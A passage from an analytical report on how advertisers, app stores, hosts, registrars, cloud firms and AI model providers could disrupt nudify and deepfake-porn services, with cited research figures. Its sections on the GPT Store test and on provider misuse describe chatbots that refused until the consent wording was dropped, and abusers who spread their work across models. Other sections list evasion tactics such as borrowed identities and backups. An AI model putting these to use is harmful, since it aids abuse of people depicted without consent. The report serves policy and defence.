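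These are all minimum counts, because the researchers found only the adverts they knew how to look for. Meta says it removed far more, over 340,000 nudify adverts between November and January, according to iGeeksBlog's *Apple pulls an AI “nudify” app after Meta ran ads for it*. The harm to victims depends on how many of those adverts ran before Meta caught them, and for how long, since an advert removed after a week has already had most of its effect.

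Meta eventually removed 85.7% of the 11,336 adverts and left 1,616 up. Just over half of the total, at least 5,909, promoted sites or publishers that had already appeared in Indicator's earlier investigations. Meta could have stopped many of those with a list of known offenders, though it would have to keep updating the list as advertisers switched pages and accounts. Indicator's *Meta ran 4,000 more ads for AI nudifiers* reports that after Meta blocked one website's adverts, the same operator ran 330 more through other pages and accounts. Facebook pages are free to create, and one that advertised a nudify app with a deepfake of an American politician was new and had no followers. Most of its videos opened on a harmless picture, such as a beach, before the explicit part. Meta said that it knows this trick and blocks many adverts that use it, but that "no system is perfect".

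The Tech Transparency Project found 332 adverts in 2026 that Meta had failed to detect and that contained AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to Ars Technica's *This is the AI men actually use* (2026). Some used photos of real children, and Meta took days to remove them. Most of the adverts promoted AI apps made in China.

Many Chinese advertisers reach Meta through an agency, which Meta may be able to pressure more effectively than a page with no followers. In July 2026 the Tech Transparency Project linked GatherOne, one of Meta's main advertising partners in China, to thousands of nudify adverts. Such an agency has a contract with Meta and many lawful clients, so it would lose a great deal if Meta dropped it. It is in the same position as the banks that served the spam shops, except that Meta chose it as a partner.

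In June 2025 Meta also sued the developer of a nudify service after more than 8,000 of its adverts had appeared in two weeks. The suit may have stopped that developer, but Indicator's count for the year kept rising. The suit targeted only one of many sellers, and San Francisco's case against the websites was similarly limited.

### How much the adverts matter

Nudify websites vary widely in how much they rely on advertising. Display adverts brought under 3% of visits to the ten busiest sites, but in January 2025 one nudify site was getting 90% of its traffic from Meta's adverts, according to 404 Media's *Instagram ads send this nudify site 90 percent of its traffic*. This is probably because customers already know the addresses of older, well-known sites, while a new site has to advertise to attract them.

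Adverts therefore affect how well other kinds of enforcement work. A nudify site that lost most of its visitors to a seizure, as the booters did, could win them back within days if an advertising platform sold it adverts. If no platform did, each seizure would hurt the owner much more.

Platforms that refused paid adverts would still carry unpaid promotion. Social media sent 5.8 million visits to the ten busiest websites over three months, and ISD traced the largest part, 1.8 million, to YouTube. X sent 1.3 million, and Facebook and Instagram together sent about 855,000. ISD's researchers found YouTube videos that promoted particular tools and explained how to get discount codes. Some of the people who post such videos are presumably affiliates, who don't need to pay the platform.

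### What the companies earn

Apple and Google take up to 30% of what users spend inside apps and sell the adverts that appear in their search results. The Tech Transparency Project suggests this income may explain why they have not been more vigilant. But the sums are small for companies of their size. Even at the full 30%, the two stores would have received less than $37 million between them from the $122 million that the April apps had earned in their lifetimes. Apple alone takes in more than $400 billion a year.

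A likelier explanation is that a missed nudify app costs the store almost nothing until a journalist finds it, while extra checks cost money and annoy lawful developers every day. The removals in the table fit this, since each batch followed an outside investigation. Both companies say they also act on their own, and Apple says it has rejected many nudify apps before publication, but outsiders can't see or count those apps. In a May letter, UltraViolet called for lawsuits, which would make missed apps cost the stores money. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that joined the letter, says 55 civil society groups backed it.

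Advertising platforms have more money at stake. Citing internal documents, Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only when its software was at least 95% certain of fraud, and charged suspected advertisers higher prices when the software was less certain. Meta replied that the estimate was rough and included many legitimate adverts, and that the documents gave a selective picture of its work against fraud.

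A 95% threshold protects honest advertisers but exposes everyone else to a lot of fraud. Suppose the software accurately gives 10,000 advertisers a 90% chance of being fraudulent. None reaches the threshold, so about 9,000 fraudulent advertisers keep running adverts to spare 1,000 honest ones. Charging them more discourages some, but Meta then earns more from each one that stays.

Nudify adverts should not need such a threshold. To catch a scam, Meta has to guess whether a seller intends to cheat its customers. The content of a nudify advert usually breaks the rules, and anyone who watches it to the end or follows its link can tell. When software is unsure, a person can check the advert, which takes much less work than investigating a company's honesty.

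### Checking who the developer is

Banning a developer from an app store does little if the same person can open another account the next day. Identity verification is meant to prevent this. Google already verifies developers who publish in its own store, and it is extending the requirement to Android apps that people install from elsewhere so that there is, in its words, "a real, accountable identity behind every app". Under the plan it announced in 2025, the requirement would begin in September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand and spread to other countries later. Students and hobbyists can use an account with lighter requirements to share an app with a limited number of devices.

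Google says verification and other measures have discouraged malicious developers, and the fall in banned accounts since 2023 is consistent with that. But checking a developer's identity does not reveal what their app will do later, and Google was already verifying developers in its store when the Tech Transparency Project found 55 undressing apps there in January 2026.

Identity verification makes a ban harder to escape. Suppose a nudify app takes in $1,000 a day, and its operator needs three days to get a copy approved under a new account. A removal costs the operator $3,000. If the operator must also spend a week finding somebody who will lend their identity for $500, the removal costs $10,500, which is close to the $14,500 that losing a payment account would cost an AI service of the same size. The gain shrinks if the operator has collected several identities in advance. Finding willing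 people may not be hard, since one nudify site already recruits strangers to take its payments.

Verification also gives a court a name to start with. A similar register of website owners would have saved San Francisco's investigators some work, though serving papers abroad would still have been slow.

Mistaken bans do more damage when bans are harder to escape. Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run Apple's App Review, says he deliberately kept its rules vague so that reviewers could judge new kinds of app. Developers can now lose every app they own for misreading those rules. Tsai quotes Shoemaker's account of an AI photo app developer whose termination notice cited manipulative or misleading behaviour but did not identify an app, version, date or screenshot. Shoemaker says a separate fraud team used to decide such cases, but that reviewers have decided them since the middle of 2026, with no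 sign that anyone checks their work. Apple may have had good evidence in that case, but developers cannot respond to evidence without knowing what it is, and honest developers have no spare identity they could use to return to the store.

Google's verification plan will also cover apps from outside its store, but not websites. An operator who cannot pass verification can offer the same tool as a website, which opens in the phone's browser without review.

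## Hosting, domain names, sign-in services and cloud computing

A website does not need an app store's approval, but it still depends on several other suppliers. They usually deal with customers automatically and have no reviewer who tries out the product.

### What each supplier can see

| Service | What it does for a small AI site | What the supplier can see |
|---|---|---|
| Domain registrar | Sells the site's address | The address, the payment, and whatever contact details the buyer gave |
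| Certificate authority | Issues the certificate that lets browsers connect securely | The address |
| Host | Stores the pages and customer records | Everything stored, if it looks |
| Delivery network | Sends pages to visitors from nearby computers and absorbs attacks | Most of what passes through, and where the site is hosted |
| Sign-in service | Lets customers log in with an account they already have | The site's name, and which of its own users log in |
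| Cloud company | Rents out the processors that run the model | Which processors the customer rents, and for how long |

Some companies sell several of these services. A host could open a customer's files, but it promises not to look through them and normally waits for a complaint. With a nudify site it rarely needs to open any files, because the front page advertises what the tool does. But if the operator hosts the site with one company and runs the model on another company's cloud, the cloud company has no front page to check. It hosts only a program that takes in pictures and sends pictures back.

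### A host that protected spammers

McColo, a Californian company, rented servers to customers who ran fake pharmacies, distributed images of child sexual abuse, and controlled six large networks of hijacked computers that sent spam. Complaints to McColo had achieved nothing. On 11 November 2008 the two carriers that connected it to the internet, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, cut it off after seeing the results of a Washington Post investigation.

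Spam fell at once, but estimates of the drop varied. Google's *2008* (2009), a review of the year's spam, puts it at 70%. Spamhaus, which publishes lists of spam sources, measured about 60% and noted that other reports ranged from 5% to 90%. The low figures probably came from companies that counted spam after their blocklists had blocked most of it.

Data from a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers support that explanation. Before the disconnection, the provider rejected up to 900,000 messages a day because they were addressed to people who did not exist. Afterwards it rejected about 50,000 a day (Clayton, 2009, *How much did shutting down McColo help?*). Simple filters were therefore already catching much of the spam that disappeared, and people probably noticed a smaller improvement in their inboxes than the headlines suggested.

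McColo briefly got back online through another carrier, Telia. Within those few hours the hijacked computers began sending spam again, so they were still infected and only needed instructions. Spam started to rise two weeks after the shutdown and was back to its old level by the second half of March 2009, according to *Spam levels recover* (Martin, 2009). If spam had fallen by 70% and then risen steadily over four months, the shutdown would have prevented about six weeks' worth of normal spam, which is a good result from two carriers' decisions.

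Later shutdowns achieved less. Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) reports that spam recovered in under a month after another host, 3FN, was closed, and in two days after a third, Real Host, was closed. Google's researchers thought that spammers had begun to build sturdier networks and run them below full capacity to attract less notice. Similarly, the second round of booter address seizures had much less effect than the first.

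### Spammers and domain registrars

Each web address ending, such as .com or .cn, has one registry, which keeps the master list of names and can therefore set the rules for every address with that ending. But in 2011 there were about 270 endings to choose from. Registrars sell the names to the public, often through resellers, and about 1,000 registrars were accredited that year.

In *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*, Liu, Levchenko and colleagues (2011) studied how spammers responded to new rules for buying .cn domains. For much of 2007 and 2008, a .cn domain cost one yuan, or 10 to 15 US cents. In December 2009 the Chinese registry began to require paper documents from buyers, and the lowest price rose to about $10. Spammers immediately stopped buying .cn domains, used up their stock over the next six weeks and then switched to Russia's .ru. The total amount of spam did not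 change.

The other case involved eNom, a registrar with about 8% of the world market and a reputation for ignoring complaints. In September 2010 it agreed to act on reports from LegitScript, a company that checks online pharmacies. Liu and colleagues had a list of 14,286 pharmacy addresses advertised in spam that autumn. Only 1,223 were registered through eNom, which suspended 825 of them. Owners moved another 151 to other registrars, and a single affiliate programme moved 100 of those within three days.

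The suspensions cost spammers money, but most came on 22 December, at least seven weeks after the spam had advertised the addresses. An earlier study had found that spammers used an address for less than six days on average, so most of the addresses had probably stopped earning money by the time eNom acted. LegitScript looked only for pharmacies, so the agreement did not threaten sellers of pirated software and fake watches.

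Suspending a nudify site's domain name should do more damage than suspending a spammer's, because the site keeps the same name for months or years. Seven weeks is too slow for a registrar to act on a spam domain, but suspending a popular nudify site's domain after that long would probably still cut off most of its regular customers, as the seizures did to the booters.

### What nudify sites rely on

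Lakatos reviewed 85 nudify sites and found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and that 53 let customers sign in with a Google account. ISD later examined the technical records of the 181 sites in its own study and found a similar concentration.

| Service | Largest suppliers among the 181 sites |
|---|---|
| Delivery and front-end hosting | Cloudflare 58%, Vercel 16% |
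| Domain registration | Namecheap 36%, GoDaddy and Cloudflare about 12% each |
| Certificates | Google 58%, Let's Encrypt 31% |
| Managing the tracking code on a page | Google 51% |

ISD concludes that a few decisions by Cloudflare, Namecheap or Google could disrupt much of the nudify trade, but adds that the operators' modern software lets them move quickly to other suppliers. The ease of moving considerably weakens ISD's conclusion. Certificates are free and automatic, so an operator who lost one could replace it in minutes. Moving to another content delivery network takes hours. If Cloudflare and Vercel both refused to serve nudify sites, about three quarters of the sites would have to move, and most would probably be back within days.

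The refusal would still help investigators, because a delivery network hides the address of the computer behind a site, which protects the site from attacks and also from complaints to its host. Some operators would move to smaller suppliers that ignore complaints, as McColo did, but those suppliers depend on carriers too.

Losing Google sign-in would be a nuisance because it would lock some customers out of accounts with unspent credits. But a site normally receives customers' email addresses when they log in through Google, so the operator could email them and ask them to choose a password. Some would not bother, and new customers might hesitate to give a password to a site like this. Nobody has measured how many sales the operator would lose as a result.

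Suppliers could disrupt an operator most by closing all of its sites. ISD had to infer from the outside which sites shared an owner. Nine sites shared one internet address and the same browser icon, which is strong evidence of a common owner. Another ten shared an address at Vercel, which is weaker evidence because hosting companies often serve unrelated customers from one address. One operator had a flagship site, a second site with a similar name, and three X accounts, each advertising to people of a different gender or sexual orientation.

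A registrar or host can look up which other sites have the same account, payment card or contact address, rather than guessing from icons. If it closed all of them on the same day, instead of only the site in the complaint, the operator could not send customers to a spare site and would have to start again, unless it had spares with other companies. Few operators seem to have worried about this so far, since so many of their sites use the same suppliers.

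### The closure of MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes was for years the best-known site for sharing fake pornographic videos of real people, with over 650,000 users. Ding and colleagues recount that it opened in February 2018, after Reddit banned a community of about 90,000 people who made such videos, and that many of them moved there. On 5 May 2025 its operators replaced the home page with a notice, quoted in NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025). They wrote that a "critical service provider" had ended its service for good, that "data loss has made it impossible to continue operation", and that they would not relaunch.

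The operators did not name the supplier or explain why it had left. The supplier may have been reacting to the Take It Down Act, which the US House of Representatives had passed a week earlier, but nobody has confirmed this. The operators may also have had their own reason to stop, since the Act was about to make publishing such videos a federal crime.

In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for the site's users elsewhere. They counted weekly activity on two large pornography sites, which they call A and B, and on an anonymous message board where people ask others to make fake pictures. They compared each section that carried fakes with a combination of other pornographic sections of the same site, whose activity had followed the same path before 28 April 2025, the day of the House vote. The gap between the section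 and its comparison over the following 23 weeks is their estimate of the combined effect of the vote and the closure.

| Section | Extra posts a week | Extra newly active posters a week |
|---|---|---|
| Site A, fakes | 737 | 111 |
| Site B, "AI-generated" | 103 | 11 |
| Site B, "Fakes" | 17, could be chance | Not estimated |
| Site B, "Celebrities" | 65 fewer, could be chance | Not estimated |
| Message board, adult requests | 3,294 | Posters are anonymous |

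The researchers conclude that people moved and the total did not fall. Their figures clearly rule out a general collapse but are weaker evidence of a move. Posting on Site A began to diverge from its comparison in mid-March, seven weeks before the closure. On Site B the main increase began in mid-June, and the site's "AI-generated" label also covers pictures of people who do not exist. The message board had been offline for 11 days in April, just before the vote. The researchers also could not follow users between sites, so some of the extra posters may have been newcomers drawn by better AI tools.

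In a random sample of 1,000 posts that started discussions on the message board, 86% asked for fake sexual images of somebody. Most of the targets seemed to be private individuals, and the posters often described them as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates.

Former MrDeepFakes users could also move to Site A, whose fakes section had about 12,000 contributors. Researchers had counted fewer than 2,000 on MrDeepFakes over its lifetime. The closure still removed any video that existed only on MrDeepFakes, at least until someone reposted a saved copy. The study could not measure this benefit because it counted only new posts.

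MrDeepFakes stayed offline because its value lay in seven years of videos and discussions, and its operators said they had no usable copy. If they had kept a backup with another company, losing the host would have disrupted the site for only a few days. The damage a host can do therefore depends mainly on whether the operator has a backup, which outsiders cannot know in advance.

A nudify site has much less to lose. Its operator can download the model again from sites that share model files, the web pages probably fit on a memory stick, and the customer records are small enough to copy every night. Telegram bots have even less that a supplier could destroy. *Telegram deepfake bots are built to survive takedowns*, by the research group Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), describes the bots as storefronts whose audience, money and image-generating computers are often elsewhere. So a host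 can do more damage to a library of abusive videos than to a tool that makes them.

### Identity checks for cloud customers

In 2023 the policy researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed requiring cloud companies to know who was using their computers to develop advanced AI, much as banks must check who their customers are to make money laundering harder. Few companies own enough processors to train the most powerful models, so the cloud is a chokepoint for training them.

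In January 2024 the US Commerce Department published a draft rule that would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report any who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks were based on an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, and the reports on an order that President Biden signed in October 2023. The rule was still a draft when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

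The rules governments did adopt also focus on training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that such thresholds do not count the computing used to run a model afterwards. It lists 20 controls that could apply at that stage, 15 of which already exist in some form as commercial products. One ties each request to a verified account. The four large suppliers in the study (Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) all do this, though their checks are less thorough than a bank's.

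Ansari also explains why the duty is harder to apply to running a model than to training one. A company that trains a large model is a big customer with a long contract, so its supplier can afford to investigate it. Running models involves huge numbers of small requests, many of them sent by software. Checking the content of each request would intrude on users' privacy far more than checking who has rented a warehouse of processors for three months.

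### Whether anyone would notice a small deployer

Suppose a nudify site makes 10,000 pictures a day and each takes one processor ten seconds. The site would need about 28 hours of processor time a day, which two processors can supply. Its computing use would look the same to its cloud company as that of a student or a small design firm. If each picture took 10¹⁵ calculations, the site would need about 2,700 years to use as much computing as one training run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations. At 10 cents a picture, it would take in $1,000 a day.

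So a check that starts only above a large amount of computing would always miss this site and any other small deployer. Adding up many small customers would not help either. Ansari notes that together they can use as much computing as one very large deployment while each stays too small to attract attention.

Unlike the other half of the Commerce Department's draft, the identity check did not depend on size. It would have covered an operator in Serbia who rented two processors from an American company, but not an operator in Ohio. The check would not have revealed what the Serbian operator was doing. As with app developers, it would have helped later, by letting the cloud company give a court a name and refuse the same person a second account. An operator who expected the check could have avoided it by borrowing somebody's identity or renting from a company in another country.

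Checking everyone is also expensive. If a check costs $2 and one small customer in 10,000 runs an abusive site, the cloud company spends $20,000 for each abusive operator it checks, and some of those operators will have given a false name. It would be much cheaper to ask for proof of identity only when somebody credibly complains about a site, and to close the account if the customer doesn't provide it within a few days. An ordinary deployer would send a copy of a passport and keep the account. Most evasive deployers would probably abandon the account and open another elsewhere, which would take them a day or so.

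An operator who needs only two processors can also buy them and run the model at home, with no cloud company to carry out a check.

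## Model providers and sites that share open-weight models

A deployer who rents a model, unlike one who runs it on their own hardware, depends on a provider that can refuse a request or close the account. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest providers, publish some figures and cases from their work against misuse.

### How a provider polices its customers

Suppose the two friends with the counselling app rent their model from Anthropic. They accept terms that list forbidden uses, and they may have to prove who they are. Few customers seem to face an identity check so far. Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, a saved copy of the company's help page, shows that in spring 2026 Anthropic was introducing the check for "a few use cases".

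Once the app is running, software does most of the checking. Classifiers, programs trained to recognize forbidden material, scan for signs of abuse. Anthropic also compares images users upload to its own services with fingerprints of known child abuse images. Anthropic (2026) says it reported 5,005 items to the American clearing house for such material in the second half of 2025. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* explains that staff investigate suspicious accounts and follow up tips from partners. The company can then warn, suspend or ban the customer, and it uses the case to improve its safeguards.

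Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in those six months. It had banned 690,000 in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2025) and 1.1 million in the six months before that (Anthropic, 2025). The counts don't separate deployers from people who just chat with Claude, and some accounts may have been banned only because the customer logged in from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. Without the total number of accounts, outsiders can't tell from these figures whether abuse is rising.

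Customers appealed 52,000 of Anthropic's bans in the second half of 2025 and won 1,700 of those appeals, or 3.3%. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong equally often, Anthropic banned about 47,000 accounts by mistake. The true number could be lower, because people who have done nothing wrong are more likely to appeal, or higher, if Anthropic rejects valid appeals.

### What the misuse reports cover

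OpenAI said in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024, or about two a month. They included scammers, hackers and governments running propaganda campaigns. Some of the operations OpenAI and Anthropic describe are small businesses with harmful products. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), one group in Cambodia posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia, typing some prompts into ChatGPT by hand and using an automated chatbot for other work. Anthropic (2025) lists a romance scam bot, a service that makes false identities and a shop for stolen payment cards.

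Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including a network of fake dating apps. The company says it chose the most notable cases and that they are not typical of misuse. Similarly, its analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for cyberattacks over a year included only those it knew enough about to study in detail.

Neither company estimates what share of the abuse it catches, and the cases show that some gets past their own checks for a while. OpenAI began investigating another Cambodian scam operation, which ran investment, romance and gambling schemes, only after a lead from WhatsApp, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026).

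A provider could estimate what share of abusive accounts its software catches by having staff review a random sample. If they found 40 abusive accounts among 20,000, and the software had already flagged 30 of those, the software would be catching about three quarters. But the staff would have to read the conversations of almost 20,000 people who had done nothing wrong, which is a good reason to do this rarely, and perhaps to have an outside auditor do it.

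### What a provider cannot see

A provider sees what the deployer sends and what the model replies. It normally doesn't see the deployer's web page, or know who the users are or what they do with the reply. If a message to the counselling app says the writer wants to die, the provider can't tell whether it came from a customer, one of the friends testing the app, or a novelist. It also can't tell whether anyone at the app will read the message.

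A request for code can look lawful even when the finished product is not. Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two units linked to Iran's security forces. Claude had refused their explicit requests to profile people and write propaganda, but it had helped with much of the software they used for surveillance. One tool was a browser extension that collected people's identities while posing as a prayer timetable. Many honest programmers ask for help with browser extensions, and most of their code looks the same as the code in this one.

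Abusers also spread their work across several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use different models at different stages of an operation, so each provider sees only part of it. OpenAI's October 2025 report describes a propaganda group, probably Russian, that came back after a ban and had ChatGPT write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models.

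The customer on record may not be the real user. Resellers pass on access to people the provider has never checked, and one group in Anthropic's report used a stolen access key for about three weeks.

A ban can also come too late. A consultant, probably working for Mali's state intelligence service, used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local models, so when Anthropic closed the account, the design work stopped but the system kept running. A nudify operator could similarly use a provider's model to write the code for the website and billing, and an open-weight model to make the pictures.

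### A test in OpenAI's own store

OpenAI should find it easiest to police the chatbots in its own GPT Store. Users make these "custom GPTs" by writing instructions for ChatGPT, sometimes adding documents or connecting other services. OpenAI runs the model, stores the instructions and reviews each chatbot before publication. *Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) tested how well the review works.

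The researchers searched the store for words such as "girlfriend", "homework" and "hacking", collected 821 chatbots and managed to test 782. Software sent each chatbot five direct requests that invited it to break a rule, and OpenAI's GPT-4o model judged the answers. A chatbot failed if any of its five answers broke the rule.

| Type of chatbot | OpenAI's rule | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Romantic | No chatbots dedicated to romantic companionship | 98.0% |
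| Academic | No academic dishonesty | About two thirds |
| Cybersecurity | No compromising other people's privacy | 7.4% |
| All 782 | | 58.7% |

The total is not a failure rate for the whole store, because the researchers searched where they expected problems, and a different mix of search words would change it. The automated judge may also have wrongly failed some chatbots. It agreed with a human on 39 of 40 answers, but if it wrongly fails one good answer in 40, a chatbot that gives five good answers has a 12% chance of failing. Such errors can't explain the result for romantic chatbots, though, many of which anyone could have identified from their names.

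Most of the failures came from OpenAI's model, not from the people who customized it. The researchers sent the same requests to 688 of the chatbots and to ordinary ChatGPT, running on GPT-4. The custom versions failed in 382 cases and GPT-4 in 362. One popular chatbot, advertised for searching and summarizing documents, wrote a whole university essay on request. Its maker probably never considered whether it should, and OpenAI could fix the fault in every chatbot at once by changing the model. The makers of some romantic chatbots did contribute to the failures, by giving them the character of a lover or adding links to similar services elsewhere.

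Whether a chatbot refuses a request can depend on how the request is worded. One of the cybersecurity chatbots gave technical help with monitoring tools when the request mentioned managing a network, but refused when the request said that the people monitored had not agreed. It helped again when the researchers left out any mention of consent, which a dishonest customer can also do.

The researchers emailed their evidence to OpenAI. Five days later, the company thanked them and asked them to report each chatbot separately on a public form, which the researchers thought was impractical for so many chatbots. After two more weeks, seven of the 459 chatbots that had failed the test were gone.

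The cost of checking can't explain this. Testing all 782 chatbots cost $10.06, or about 1.3 cents each, so checking 100,000 would cost about $1,300. Paying a person to spend five minutes on each would cost about $125,000. OpenAI may not have thought essay-writing chatbots were worth removing, and its newer models may behave differently. But its staff reviewed these chatbots before publication and could have read every instruction in them, whereas a provider knows far less about an app that somebody else runs.

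### For and against working through upstream companies

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares ways a government could deal with people who modify models. It calls the company that trains a model the upstream developer, and anyone who changes it a downstream developer. The change may be fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, or software built around the model to give it new abilities. The definition excludes people who use a model unchanged, so it covers only some deployers.

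The government could put duties on downstream developers, such as registering, testing the modified model or reporting incidents. It could make upstream developers control what others do with their models. Or it could add no new rules, publish voluntary guidance and leave the rest to ordinary liability law.

Working through upstream developers has an advantage because they are few and well resourced, while there are thousands of downstream developers, many of them tiny. Many upstream companies already watch for violations of their terms, limit fine-tuning and test how a modified model might behave, so a law could make these practices mandatory for all of them. It could also require them to refuse customers with a record of abuse, though that would need some shared register of offenders.

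An upstream company can also catch mistakes that an ordinary deployer would miss. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning a model on harmless, widely used data weakened its safety training. If the two friends fine-tuned their model on transcripts of counselling sessions, they could unknowingly make it worse at handling a suicidal user. The provider could run its own safety tests on the new version before letting them use it.

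The main objection is that a regulator would have nobody to act against if a downstream developer bypassed the controls, because the upstream company would have met its duty and the developer would have none. Upstream companies also can't foresee every harmful change, and some customers can hide the purpose of their fine-tuning. Most of these duties would be impractical for open-weight models.

A company that faces a penalty for its customers' misconduct also has a reason to forbid too much. A blanket ban on fine-tuning is the safest choice for the provider, but it would stop a hospital from adapting a model to its own records and the friends from making their model a better listener. Williams and colleagues warn that this could hold back innovation and strengthen companies that are already powerful. Many of these companies also compete with their customers. Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's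 access to its models when a rival planned to buy Windsurf, and a legal duty to restrict risky customers would give providers a respectable excuse for such decisions. Closer monitoring would also mean keeping more private conversations for longer.

Williams and colleagues still conclude that upstream duties will be necessary, along with voluntary guidance for both upstream and downstream developers. They would hold direct duties in reserve for downstream developers who knowingly weaken a model's safeguards or have reason to think they have made it unacceptably dangerous. Those developers would have to register and show that they had dealt with the risk. This plan is sensible for the most capable models but would do little about nudify tools, because the reserve duties would apply only to people who modify a model that the law already regulates. Williams and colleagues expect such laws to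 concentrate on the most powerful models, so a small image model that can make fake nudes of a classmate might never be covered.

### Open-weight models and add-on files

A trained model is a large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn a request into a picture or text. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so other people can run the model or train it further.

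Further training can undo a developer's precautions. The developers of Wan, an open-weight video model, say they removed all inappropriate material from its training data, but people have since trained it to make sexual videos.

Changing a whole model used to take expensive equipment. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, made it possible with cheaper equipment. Suppose one layer of a model is a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, or a million. LoRA leaves that grid unchanged and trains two thin ones, say 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000. Multiplying these gives a full-sized grid of small corrections to add to the original. Training then sets only 16,000 numbers instead of a million, so it needs much less memory and time.

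The result is a small add-on file that people can share without the base model and load into their own copy of it. Most add-ons have innocent purposes, such as teaching the model a drawing style or what a company's product looks like, but an add-on can also teach it one person's face and body. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that some makers claimed to have used as few as 20 photographs, and that one tutorial promised results in 15 minutes.

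### Models of real people

People publish these files on model-sharing sites, where others can find and download them. Hawkins and colleagues studied the two best known for image models, Hugging Face and Civitai, up to December 2024. On Civitai they found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", almost all of them meant to produce realistic pictures of a particular person. People had downloaded them 14.9 million times. Four fifths were LoRA add-ons.

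Some of the subjects were hardly celebrities, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The researchers also sorted a smaller set of popular models by hand, and 96% of those that depicted real people depicted women. Few uploaders openly advertised sexual use. About 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy", but only 77 were tagged "nude". The share of those 14.9 million downloads that led to sexual fakes is unknown, because download counts don't show what people made and the researchers chose not to generate any pictures.

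The two sites had different rules, and the hand-sorted set suggests that the difference mattered.

| | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Rule on real people at the time | No content published without the consent of the people it represents | No sexual or suggestive pictures of real people, but no clear ban on models that could make them |
| Popular Stable Diffusion and Flux models checked | 5,158 | 10,191 |
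| Models of real people among them | 197 (4%) | 1,884 (18%) |

The gap between the two sites is hard to interpret because the researchers looked only at add-on files on Civitai but at all kinds of modified models on Hugging Face, and people who want models of celebrities may prefer Civitai. Hugging Face's stricter rule did not keep out the 197 models found there, none of which gave any sign that the person had agreed. Hugging Face relied on users to report violations.

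Civitai did much better with models of children. The researchers found none designed to produce realistic pictures of minors. The company said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models for making child abuse images and was removing five to ten such models a month. A site that checks uploads before publishing them can therefore keep out most of the openly labelled files in a category.

Banning the busiest uploaders would also have been easy. One account had uploaded 975 of the "Celebrity" models, though about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one. Money doesn't seem to have motivated many of them, since tips for these models totaled roughly $1,500, or about four cents a model. Payment companies therefore had little influence over the uploaders, but they had a great deal over Civitai, which banned models of real people in May 2025 while under pressure from its card processor.

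### Where the deleted files went

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, traced what happened to such files by studying a section of the anonymous message board 4chan where people ask others to make fake sexual images. They collected 3,661 discussions from 41 days in early 2026 and identified 24,105 fake pictures and videos with the help of detection software.

Users had also posted links to 4,216 modified models, 1,451 of which their publishers had described as sexual. Of the sexual models, 98.7% were available through a single archive site, which the researchers do not name. Almost every model they traced there had first appeared on Hugging Face or Civitai. The original site had deleted 63% of the traced models at least once, but people could still download them from the archive.

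Deleting a file after publication therefore does little to stop people who already know where to look. Cui and colleagues conclude that the sharing sites should concentrate on checking files before publishing them. Deleting files that get through may still put off some newcomers, as blocked search words may do in the app stores. About 40% of the sexual models did not depict any particular person, so some of the files still on the original sites may not have broken any rule.

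The archive supplies almost everything, but its users could replace it fairly easily if several of them keep copies of the files. Closing it would do lasting damage only if the collection had no backup, as apparently happened with MrDeepFakes. Its add-ons will become outdated, however. Each works only with the base model it was made for, or with close relatives, so people who move to a newer base model need new add-ons. If the large sites refused to publish those, each new generation of models would start with fewer public add-ons.

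That would protect celebrities more than anyone else. Cui and colleagues estimate that 55.8% of the fakes showed people who were not celebrities. Their software classified 88 of 100 test images correctly, so the true share could be several points higher or lower. They describe this as a shift from the 4.7% found in earlier research, but part of the difference arises because the earlier researchers studied places that specialized in celebrities.

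Making a fake nude of a colleague no longer requires an add-on trained on images of her, because newer tools can work from one photograph, and a video model can animate it. Among the pictures that the software could trace to a model, the version of Stable Diffusion most popular for celebrity add-ons made 36% of the pictures of celebrities but only 18% of the rest. Sharing sites can refuse to host a model with a woman's name on it, but they can't screen photographs that users never upload to them.

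### How many deployers rent their models

Open-weight models are the most common on 4chan. According to the same software, the Stable Diffusion family made about 42% of the traceable pictures, Flux made 15%, and Wan made two thirds of the videos. But an open-weight model can run on a company's computers, and that company may be able to refuse requests.

| Where the model runs | Who could refuse | What that company sees |
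|---|---|---|
| On its maker's own service | The model provider | Every request and reply |
| An open-weight model on another company's ready-made service | The company running it | Every request and reply |
| An open-weight model on processors the deployer rents | The cloud company | Which processors, and for how long |
| An open-weight model on the deployer's own computer | Nobody | Nothing |

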